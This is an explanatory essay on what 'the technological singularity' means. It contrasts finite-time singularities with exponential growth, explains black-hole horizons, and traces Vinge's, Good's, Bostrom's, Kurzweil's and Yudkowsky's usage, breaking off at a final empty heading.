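# The technological singularity as a point in time, and what "after the singularity" means

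## What a singularity is in mathematics and in physics

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technology changes faster than people can follow. Writers on technology, especially the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, took the word from mathematics and physics, where it has older and more exact meanings.

People usually speak of the singularity as a date. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, put it at around 2045. Others think it has already come. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he had started to think about what comes next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic,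 told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun, and printed the speech in *Import AI 477* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, places humanity only in the "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Altman's own statements are hard to put in order. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon" and said in July 2026 that we were in the singularity, but on 6 December 2026 he described the present as "on the eve" of it. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports the December remark and adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

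One long-standing view is that the singularity will never arrive. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay reposted in 2026, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity "is always near, and never comes". *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (den Otter, 1998) quotes a similar claim by Michael Lorrey, another member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists: "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached." den Otter disagreed, arguing that if the word means the emergence of superintelligence, it refers to "a real event at a certain (fixed) point in time" (quoted in Legg, 1998, under the same subject line).

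The sceptical view contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the singularity is infinitely far away, so nobody can reach it. The second is that it has no "after", so phrases like "life after the singularity" describe nothing. Both claims depend on the idea of infinity, so we start with which curves reach infinity and which do not.

### Growth curves and asymptotes

On a graph of a growing quantity, such as computer speed, against time, the slope of the curve at any moment is the rate of growth at that moment. A curve can keep getting steeper forever without becoming vertical. Some curves, however, have a vertical asymptote, which is a vertical line at a definite date. As time approaches that date, the curve rises past every height without ever touching the line.

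The table sets one curve of each kind side by side.

| t | 2^t | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.414 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.866 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.986 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no value |

The middle column shows exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. The quantity doubles every unit of time, reaching 1,024 at t = 10 and about 1.3 × 10^30 at t = 100. It is still finite then and at every later time.

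The right-hand column shows hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. These intervals add up to 1, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before t = 1, where the formula divides by zero and has no value. The slope of 2^t is always about 0.69 times its height, while the slope of 1/(1 − t) is its height squared, so at a height of 100 the hyperbolic curve is climbing at 10,000 per unit of time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the general case, in which the quantity exceeds every finite level before the date of the asymptote. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity.

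People often confuse exponential growth with growth towards a singularity, because they use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". The computer scientist Ed Felten explains the difference in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre. A bank account that earns 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double. Computing capacity also grew exponentially, but it doubled every 18 months, so in fifty years it doubled some 33 times and increased roughly ten-billion-fold. Neither was approaching an asymptote, which would require the doubling time to keep shrinking towards zero. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to grow this way, and he adds that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

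That last remark is overstated. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment under the post that the growth rate of the human population rose over the long run from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Such accelerating growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it need not reach infinity on any date. Ord gives examples of super-exponential curves that stay finite at all times, and the exact condition that separates them from curves with an asymptote. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; people who use models with an asymptote typically think that the model will stop matching reality before that point.

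Kelly's "always near" argument depends on this distinction. An exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes seems to turn almost vertical near the right-hand edge of the chart. Extending the chart by ten years flattens that section and makes the curve look almost vertical at the new edge instead. Someone plotting the same graph in 1800 would have seen a singularity just ahead. The argument is right about exponentials, so the point where the curve seems to turn vertical can't be used to date a singularity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, concedes that an exponential looks the same everywhere. But the argument fails for a hyperbola. The asymptote of 1/(1 − t) stays at t = 1 however the curve is redrawn, and an observer at t = 0.99 is ten times closer to it than an observer at t = 0.9.

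### Singularities without infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Becoming infinite is only one way this can happen. Three simple functions, each with a singularity at x = 0, show how singularities can differ.

A familiar example is the function 1/x. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and −1,000 at x = −0.001. It has no value at x = 0. Replacing x with 1 − t gives the right-hand column of the table.

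The function |x| gives the distance of x from zero, so both 3 and −3 yield 3. Its graph is a V that falls with a slope of −1, reaches zero, and rises with a slope of +1. At the corner, the function equals 0 and nothing becomes infinite, but the function has no slope there because the slopes on the two sides differ. With time on the horizontal axis, this singularity would have an exact date and an ordinary "before" and "after".

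The square root of x is 0 at x = 0, but its slope there is infinite. As x approaches 0 from above, the curve gets lower and steeper. Its height is 0.1 and its slope 5 at x = 0.01, 0.01 and 50 at x = 0.0001, and 0.001 and 500 at x = 0.000001. If x is time and the height is how much somebody has learned, the learning is infinitely fast at the first instant, yet a hundredth of a unit of time later it has produced only 0.1. An infinite speed does not by itself produce an infinite amount, and anyone who argues from "infinitely fast learning" has to account for that.

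### The two places in a black hole

The other source of the metaphor is the black hole, a region of space and time from which nothing can escape, not even light. Writers on technology tend to confuse two features of a black hole, the singularity and the event horizon.

The event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines it as the surface formed by the points of no return. Light can escape from just outside this surface but not from inside it. If the Sun could become a black hole, its horizon would have a radius of about 3 kilometres, according to Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, an astronomy textbook. Nothing at a horizon has to be infinite or even extreme. For example, a couple of hundred million solar masses of water at its ordinary density would lie inside its own horizon.

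General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, breaks down at a black hole's central singularity. The curvature of space and time grows without bound as one approaches it, and so does the tidal force, the difference in pull that stretches a falling body. Hamilton and McMaken (2026) argue in *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* that it is a mistake to call the singularity a point, as popular books do, because two people who fall in from different directions never meet there and lose all contact with each other well before reaching it. Strictly speaking, the singularity is not a location, because it has no well-behaved geometry and physicists therefore do not count it as part of spacetime. The theory can describe regions close to the singularity, but not the singularity itself.

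Inside a black hole's horizon, the coordinates for time and for distance from the centre swap roles, so the singularity lies ahead of a falling astronaut in time. She cannot avoid it, and *Lectures on General Theory of Relativity* (2016) compares trying to do so to trying to avoid next Monday. She also cannot see it coming, contrary to a common belief that *Falling into the Schwarzschild black hole. Important details* (2008) corrects.

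Suppose this astronaut flashes a light at every tick of her watch. A distant observer receives the flashes at intervals that grow without limit, because light from nearer the horizon takes longer to get out. The flash she sends while crossing never arrives, and she seems to hang frozen just above the horizon, growing redder and fainter until she can't be detected. She sees her own watch run normally and crosses the horizon without noticing, and no measurement she could make on the spot would reveal where it was.

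*Insights into the Evolution of Horizons from Non-Orthogonal Temporal Coordinates* (2007) puts the two records into figures. In the time coordinate of the distant observer, the astronaut does not reach even the horizon in any finite time. By her own watch she reaches the singularity after

(π/2) × (R/c) × √(R/r),

where R is her starting distance from the centre, r the radius of the horizon and c the speed of light. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about 4 million Suns. If she dropped from rest at twice the radius of its horizon, the formula gives her about three minutes. An infinite reading on one clock is thus compatible with a short wait on another, and with arrival.

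The astronaut goes on living after she crosses the horizon, though nobody outside will ever learn what happens to her. But her path ends at the singularity, and general relativity contains no later moment for her. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there and that a better one would describe what happens.

It matters whether a writer means the horizon or the centre of a black hole, and writers often mean both. Kelly describes an object that passes a point of no return, which is the horizon, and then calls this a "disruption on the way to infinity", which belongs to the centre. Kurzweil replied that the metaphor concerns only the horizon and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) deliberately uses both, with the centre standing for an intelligence so great that ordinary measures of it lose their meaning, and the horizon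 for the limit on what people can foresee. An article abstract on a science blog, Science 2.0's *Singularity*, also separates an "infinite singularity" from a "horizon singularity", but rejects both as forecasts. Altman's statement that humanity has passed the event horizon and that things are "much less weird" than one would expect fits the physics rather well, because a person who crosses a real horizon notices nothing weird. This also means that nobody could confirm such a crossing by looking around.

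### Four senses of the word

In talk of technology, "the singularity" has meant four different things.

- It has meant a finite-time singularity in a model of progress, a date before which some modelled quantity, such as the capability of AI, exceeds every finite level.
- It has meant the arrival of superhuman AI, that is, AI that surpasses the best humans at essentially all intellectual work, which is close to the event that den Otter wanted the word to name.
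- It has meant a period of very fast change, as when Clark says that the singularity has begun and that the pace of science as a whole will now speed up.
- And it has meant a prediction horizon, the limit beyond which a given observer can no longer foresee events.

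## What Vernor Vinge meant by the word

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in AI or in enhanced humans. He thought that nobody living before the event could foresee much of what came after it, so his use also includes a prediction horizon. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. He was less consistent about whether the singularity is a moment or a period of years.

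### The Omni column and *Marooned in Realtime*

By his own account, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a 900-word column for the magazine Omni. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* (2023) reproduces the central passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that this would bring history to a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He mentioned no infinite quantity and gave no date beyond "soon", but he complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between for its world to remain intelligible.

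The black hole was an awkward choice of image. Vinge picked its centre, where general relativity gives a falling astronaut no later moment, but he wanted to convey that nobody can see in, which is a property of the horizon. He clearly expected the world to continue afterwards, since he wrote that it would pass beyond human understanding.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set at such a later moment. A few people emerge from stasis fields after some fifty million years and find nobody else left on Earth. According to SF Encyclopedia, the novel implies that the singularity took place during the period they skipped. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, quotes one character's explanation at length. In this account, almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, and by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself. The speaker guesses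 that by mid-century they could achieve any goal that anyone could state objectively and without contradiction, and that fifty years later they would have goals the survivors could not understand. The speaker refuses to call this an extinction and calls it a singularity, meaning a place where "extrapolation breaks down" and the new models needed are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

The singularity in this speech is the point where one set of models stops working and is replaced by another that only someone cleverer can use. It can't be an asymptote, because growth of the kind the speech describes stays finite on every date. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book on long-term thinking, the writer Stewart Brand gives a steeper account of the same plot, in which innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the record stopped. Shrinking intervals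 like these would fit a curve with an asymptote, but a record that breaks off after a few steps can't show whether the curve had one.

Vinge chose the novel's dates to suit the story. Brand reports that in a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that the real singularity would come within his readers' lifetimes.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium that March. He expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" and named four ways technology might cause it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He thought amplifying human intelligence was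 very likely easier than building an AI from scratch.

Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. He believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he added in 2003, still calls this range reasonable, and four years of it remain.

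Kelly's objection to dating the singularity from an exponential chart does not apply to Vinge, because he used the trend only to estimate when hardware would be good enough for a certain kind of mind. Whether such a mind exists in a given year is a matter of fact, even if people may disagree about how to test for it.

Vinge called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded" and a new reality takes over. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the paper, has "our old models". The word "old" makes it clearer that people's description of the world stops working, while the world continues under rules that would need a different description.

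Vinge's essay does not describe anything becoming infinite. He writes of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but he uses "exponential" loosely. He comes closer to a true finite-time singularity when he suggests that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", though he does not ask whether the shrinking intervals have a finite sum. Elsewhere in the original, he compares the singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, the abrupt front that can form when a gas moves faster than sound. Pressure and density jump across the front but stay finite, and there is gas on both sides. This comparison fits his meaning much better than the black hole does, but he dropped it from the revised version.

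Vinge's essay also uses "after" in the ordinary calendar sense. He asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", and answers only with analogies, such as the rise of humankind. People would then be living in "the Post-Human era". He admits that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty.

Vinge had more in mind than faster thinking. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be some 57,000 years of subjective time. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, with the dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. So he did not expect speed alone to bring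 unlimited understanding, and he believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

### How Vinge differed from von Neumann

Vinge acknowledged in the 1993 essay that he was not the first to use the word about technology. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used it in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computer science. Ulam recalls one conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

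That sentence is all there is, and it is Ulam's paraphrase. He does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The function e^(1/x) has one at x = 0, and its value drops from about 22,000 at x = 0.1 to about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. Both men knew the technical term, but Ulam may have used "essential" simply to mean "fundamental". His sentence contains no date and no reference to machine intelligence.

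Vinge concluded that von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that progress without it would lead only to a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he agreed with von Neumann that the situation would become unknowable, but for a different reason. In von Neumann's version, progress would become too advanced, whereas Vinge thought that technology would create something smarter than people.

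Vinge's reading is fair, though one sentence of paraphrase can't prove it. The difference matters for dating the singularity, because a process that merely keeps speeding up has no point at which the singularity occurs, unless its curve has an asymptote. The arrival of the first superhuman mind would be such a point. Vinge also credited the statistician I. J. Good with recognizing, in the 1960s, that such a mind could set off a runaway increase in intelligence.

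### The 1998 debate: singularity or horizon

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify Vinge's concept of the singularity. He invited 34 people to comment on it, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and everyone then debated the concept on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

In his replies to commentators, Vinge reduced the idea to the claims that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He told three of the commentators that he did not mean anything would become infinite. He conceded to one of them, Peter McCluskey, that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness, and said he liked "the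 transcendence" as an alternative, apart from its religious associations. He had wanted to borrow from mathematics and relativity the idea of a place where a simple, smooth model stops working and people need a more complicated one.

He also softened his claim about what people can know. In 1995 he told the magazine Wired that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark included in Elon University's collection of predictions. After several commentators objected to this in 1998, Vinge defended a "mild form of the claim", that a superhuman world would be less knowable than earlier ones, but admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong form. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though he noticed that Vinge still liked to use the word.

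The argument on the list turned to whether "horizon" would be the better term. On 14 September Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, had proposed calling each jump in the general speed of progress a "Horizon" and the total remaking of the world by superintelligences a "Transcendence". He remarked that people who ask whether we are already in the Horizon tend to answer yes when they think of the past and no when they think of the future.

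Two days later Vinge sent the list his two statements, and Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Michael Lorrey quoted this complaint and argued that nobody ever reaches the singularity. He took it to be the limit of how far ahead each person can see, and thought that people become more intelligent as they approach it, so they can see further. They still consider themselves human and think of "superhuman" as something yet to come. He thought that internet users might already be past that limit for people who live without modern technology.

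den Otter, who wanted a fixed date, replied that those two groups still belong to one species, while superintelligences would be like "a completely alien life form". Emmanuel Charpentier sided with Lorrey. There might be many horizons, he wrote, one in every field of knowledge or ability, with everyone "constantly walking toward it". The idea of a single change that ends history reminded him of Marx.

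Vinge answered on 19 September. He agreed that "horizon" would be the more proper description for someone who becomes superhuman, but he preferred to keep "singularity" for two reasons.

One reason Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon" was the size of the change he expected, which was comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He associated "horizon" with earlier technological horizons, which people had coped with because the human mind is flexible. He added that "augmented participants might take" the change "in stride".

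His other reason was that "horizon" implies a traveller who remains the same person throughout the journey. Vinge doubted this, and compared the change to the growth of a fertilized egg, or an embryo of four cells, into a child. He thought such a change too large for "horizon" to fit, although one could argue that the embryo has simply been enhanced, and the child certainly encompasses it. He also drew a comparison with distributed systems, in which fluid, changeable processes share work across a network. If some of those processes had minds at or above the human level, the notion of a lasting self would be harder to maintain, and it would be hard to see the change as "us" moving on to better things. He granted that "horizon" has the one advantage of implying that change continues.

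Vinge had been using the embryo comparison for some years. In a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly, reposted as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that a creature a million or a billion times bigger than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the cell you grew from. He said this began to sound like death. When Kelly said it sounded like birth, Vinge replied, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly."

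His concession settles part of the dispute. If a mind keeps growing, the limit of its foresight moves ahead of it, and Lorrey is right that the mind never reaches that limit. The limit does not move for people who do not grow, and for them the first superhuman mind can appear on a particular day. The argument from size depends on this difference, since Vinge allowed that the enhanced participants might hardly be troubled.

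The argument from identity is more fundamental, but it proves less than he wanted. Perhaps no single person would persist from before the singularity to after it, in which case nobody could say "I have passed through the singularity". But an embryo becomes a child gradually, with no instant at which the embryo stops and the child starts, and the child's life still comes after the embryo's. The analogy therefore supports an "after" but not a point in time. It only makes it doubtful whether anyone who existed before the singularity would still exist after it.

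### The 2005 slides and the length of a takeoff

Vinge explained the name most carefully in his slides for two talks in 2005. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined the transition as the development of "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". He called it a singularity for two reasons. In mathematics, the word means a place where some kind of regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The corner in the V-shaped graph of |x| is an example. In physics, it means a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less predictable than before. His reference list included a paper in which Johansen and Sornette find a finite-time singularity in population and economic data, and he commented that they had come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

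Vinge gave no year in the slides, but he asked how long "the transition through the Singularity" would take and distinguished two cases. In a soft takeoff, the transition lasts for years, and its exact beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". In a hard takeoff, it is over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious warning signs. He had used the two terms since at least 1998 but changed the numbers over time. The April figures below are from Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*.

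| Vinge's text | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of 2003 | a few hundred hours | decades, perhaps more than a century |
| Slides, April 2005 | a few days, or a few hours | years |
| Slides, September 2005 | perhaps under 100 hours | years |

For most purposes, a hard takeoff can be treated as a point in time. On a one-metre timeline of the century, a takeoff lasting 100 hours would take up about a tenth of a millimetre, and a historian could date it to the week. It would feel much longer to the minds involved. If they thought a million times faster than people, as in Vinge's example of the prisoner, they would experience those 100 hours as about 11,400 years.

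On the same timeline, a soft takeoff of twenty years would be 20 centimetres long. People could then agree that 1950 came before it and that some distant year would come after it, but still disagree about every year in between. Altman's shifting statements about whether humanity is in the singularity or on the eve of it are what one would expect during a soft takeoff, but also just what one would expect if people were using a vague word about a fast-moving industry.

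Vinge had run into this problem in his message of 16 September 1998. One path he described was a very gentle takeoff in which people and their machines gradually form a single larger organism, an idea known as Metaman. He recalled that somebody in the audience at a 1982 AI conference "figured this version had happened centuries ago". He also put under one heading the case where the singularity never happens and the case where it "is not recognizable". These outcomes are very different for a forecaster, because there is an "after" only if the singularity happens.

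In 1998, Vinge considered a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because he thought programmers might fail to manage the complexity of large software. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which would leave time to plan. He wrote in the September slides that a hard takeoff might resemble an avalanche or an earthquake, with an onset "quite possibly beyond any rational planning".

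### How far his usage supports a point and an "after"

Vinge's writing strongly and consistently supports the idea of an "after." He spoke of the "post-Singularity world" in 1993, and he described one in a 1996 essay that he attached to his 1998 replies. In it, billions of minds are linked, many of them superhuman, and they join into larger minds to work on a hard problem, then separate when the work is done. He also suggested that after the singularity any goal that humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable, and then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He had little confidence in these pictures, and in his April 2005 slides he compared himself to a tadpole speculating on the management of wetlands. But he never argued that the limits of foresight meant nothing would come after the singularity.

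Vinge gives weaker support for treating the singularity as a point in time, because he did not settle which event marks it. In the 1993 essay he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and a few pages later he says the same of the "intellectual runaway". But a superhuman mind might exist for years before it, or anyone, managed to build a better one. In the 2001 interview he started from an earlier stage, a human-equivalent intelligence, after which things would "very soon" be very different. The singularity could therefore be dated to any of three events. In a hard takeoff all three might happen within days of each other, so the choice would matter little. In a soft takeoff they could be decades apart, and two people who both followed Vinge could disagree about whether the singularity had happened.

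Vinge told the commentators in 1998 that his scenarios did not fit together. He asked them to start from his two statements, neither of which specifies a moment. The statements require only that superhuman intelligence comes to exist and that progress is harder to understand from then on. On this minimal reading, the singularity has a before and an after, and its date is as precise as the arrival of the first superhuman mind turns out to be.

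## How later writers changed the meaning

In the 1998 debate, Vinge told the researcher Anders Sandberg that people could reasonably use the word "singularity" in several ways, and that Vinge's own use covered only one form of progress and its consequences. Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Most concern fast technological change, machines that improve themselves, the emergence of superhuman intelligence, or a limit on foresight. A less familiar one is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

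The ninth meaning is progress that becomes infinitely fast within a finite time. Sandberg thought few people, if any, found this plausible. The possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point, a theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe, which have no "after". Sandberg complained that the name "singularity" had still led people to assume every version involves a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss them all as unphysical.

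### A mechanism without the word

Many later versions borrow their mechanism from I. J. Good, who described it in 1965 without using the word "singularity". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

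Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg leaves out this condition when he quotes Good, but Tim Tyler includes it in *The Singularity is Nonsense*.

This account describes an event, the completion of the first such machine, and the process it sets off. Ord observes that Good left the repetition implicit, with one machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. Good also left the pace open. If every machine were 10% more capable than its designer and took a year to build, capability would double about every seven years, which is ordinary exponential growth. For capability to reach infinity by a fixed date, the machines would have to build their successors faster and faster. Good's argument alone therefore gives no reason to expect an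 asymptote, and "after" in his account means a world in which machines do the inventing.

He thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century. Hanson invited him to the 1998 debate, but he was not among the thirteen people who sent comments.

### Three things that need not arrive together

One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comment has the title *Singularity and Predictability*. He complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, used "the singularity" for at least three distinct things:

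- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technology starts to develop extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman AI.
- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Any of these could happen without the others. Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises at a steady rate. If human ability runs from 90 to 110 on some scale and machine ability rises 10 points a year, machines would go from below the weakest human to above the strongest in two years, so superintelligence would arrive without verticality.

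Bostrom thought Vinge believed in verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability, but could not tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. He asked what people should say if the first two came true but unpredictability did not: that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misunderstood its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

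If superhuman intelligence arrived and people successfully predicted what followed, this would still be a singularity by Vinge's definition, because he considered the arrival of superhuman intelligence its essence. The successful predictions would count against the complete unknowability that his intuition still favoured in 1998, but not against his milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. If the singularity is defined as a prediction horizon, the same events would not count as one. Bostrom wanted to leave unpredictability out of the definition because he thought it created "a mental block".

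His examples show a disagreement that his question does not cover. He considered a world with advanced nanotechnology (machines that assemble almost anything from molecules) but no superhuman AI. He wrote that progress would be very fast by today's standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because hard design problems would still take years to solve. He thought there might be one with superhuman AI but no nanotechnology, because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. In both cases he seems to decide by the speed of change.

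Vinge agreed with Bostrom about nanotechnology but called verticality only "a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. They would therefore disagree if superhuman AI arrived and the world took fifty years to change. Vinge would call that a soft takeoff and date the singularity somewhere within it, while by Bostrom's test of speed there would be no singularity.

Bostrom later abandoned the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he says the book is not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'".

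### A date from a smooth curve

Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from a new kind of mind to the pace of change. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He bases his forecast on his law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg explains it, each stage of technology provides better methods for creating the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which increases the growth rate itself. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it and growth continues.

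In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extended technological trends to arrive at 2045 as the year of the singularity. He chose that year because he expected the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The singularity page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, lists some of these trends: computer chips, internet speeds, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

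Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on the threshold he picked. If computing power doubles every 18 months, raising the threshold a thousandfold moves the date fifteen years later. The choice would hardly matter on a curve with a vertical asymptote. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t), for example, reaches 1,000 at t = 0.999 and 1,000,000 at t = 0.999999.

Writers still confuse the two kinds of curve. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to a function that has usually "shot off toward infinity" and identifies it as the rate of progress. It then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil's reply to Kelly shows that he meant the name only as a metaphor.

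Kurzweil had considered steeper curves in a 1999 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg (2013) quotes in *Models of Technological Singularity*. In the models they discussed, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date if it grows at a rate equal to its size raised to a power greater than 1. Kurzweil found such a rate hard to justify in theory. He preferred a rate equal to the size of knowledge multiplied by its logarithm. He based this on an analogy with the internet, which serves more people as it grows but whose value to each of them rises only logarithmically.

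That rule gives a double exponential, such as 2^(2^t). It equals 16 at t = 2, 65,536 at t = 4 and a 309-digit number at t = 10, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because he considered infinite information too unlikely. For him, "after the singularity" therefore means a higher part of the same curve.

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about whether the curve has this shape. Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis objected that the data were not independent and that Kurzweil's method was faulty. If Modis is right, change is fastest around now, and it would slow down "after the singularity".

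### Three schools and where they conflict

In 2007, the AI writer Yudkowsky divided believers in the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reproduces his list.

The accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological advances speed up later ones, while people intuitively expect change to continue at the pace they are used to. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

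Yudkowsky put Vinge in the event horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. In the strong version, people would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. It holds that minds smarter than people could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that this would work like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. The threshold of one is sharp. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others, the process would die out after about ten improvements in total, including the first. If each triggered 1.1, the hundredth round alone would bring nearly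 14,000. Yudkowsky expected the ascent to end at physical limits, so his version did not require an infinity either.

All three core claims could be true together. The strong claims collide over what happens once AI surpasses people:

- Smooth curves conflict with the explosion. Once fast hardware takes over the research from human brains, a curve fitted to the pace of human work no longer applies.
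- Smooth curves conflict with the event horizon only if someone extends them past the arrival of superhuman AI. Kurzweil could be right about the date and Vinge about everything later.
- The explosion conflicts with the event horizon because anyone who expects superhuman minds to rebuild themselves up to the limits of physics has already predicted something about them.

Sandberg treated Yudkowsky's division as a development of Bostrom's. The two lists match fairly well, although Bostrom listed things that might happen and Yudkowsky listed reasons for expecting them. Yudkowsky's labels also simplify the views of the people he applied them to. Vinge expected an intellectual runaway as well as a horizon. By 1998 he also found it more and more plausible that people could understand superhuman minds in general terms, though this went against his intuition.

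### Strict definitions and everyday use

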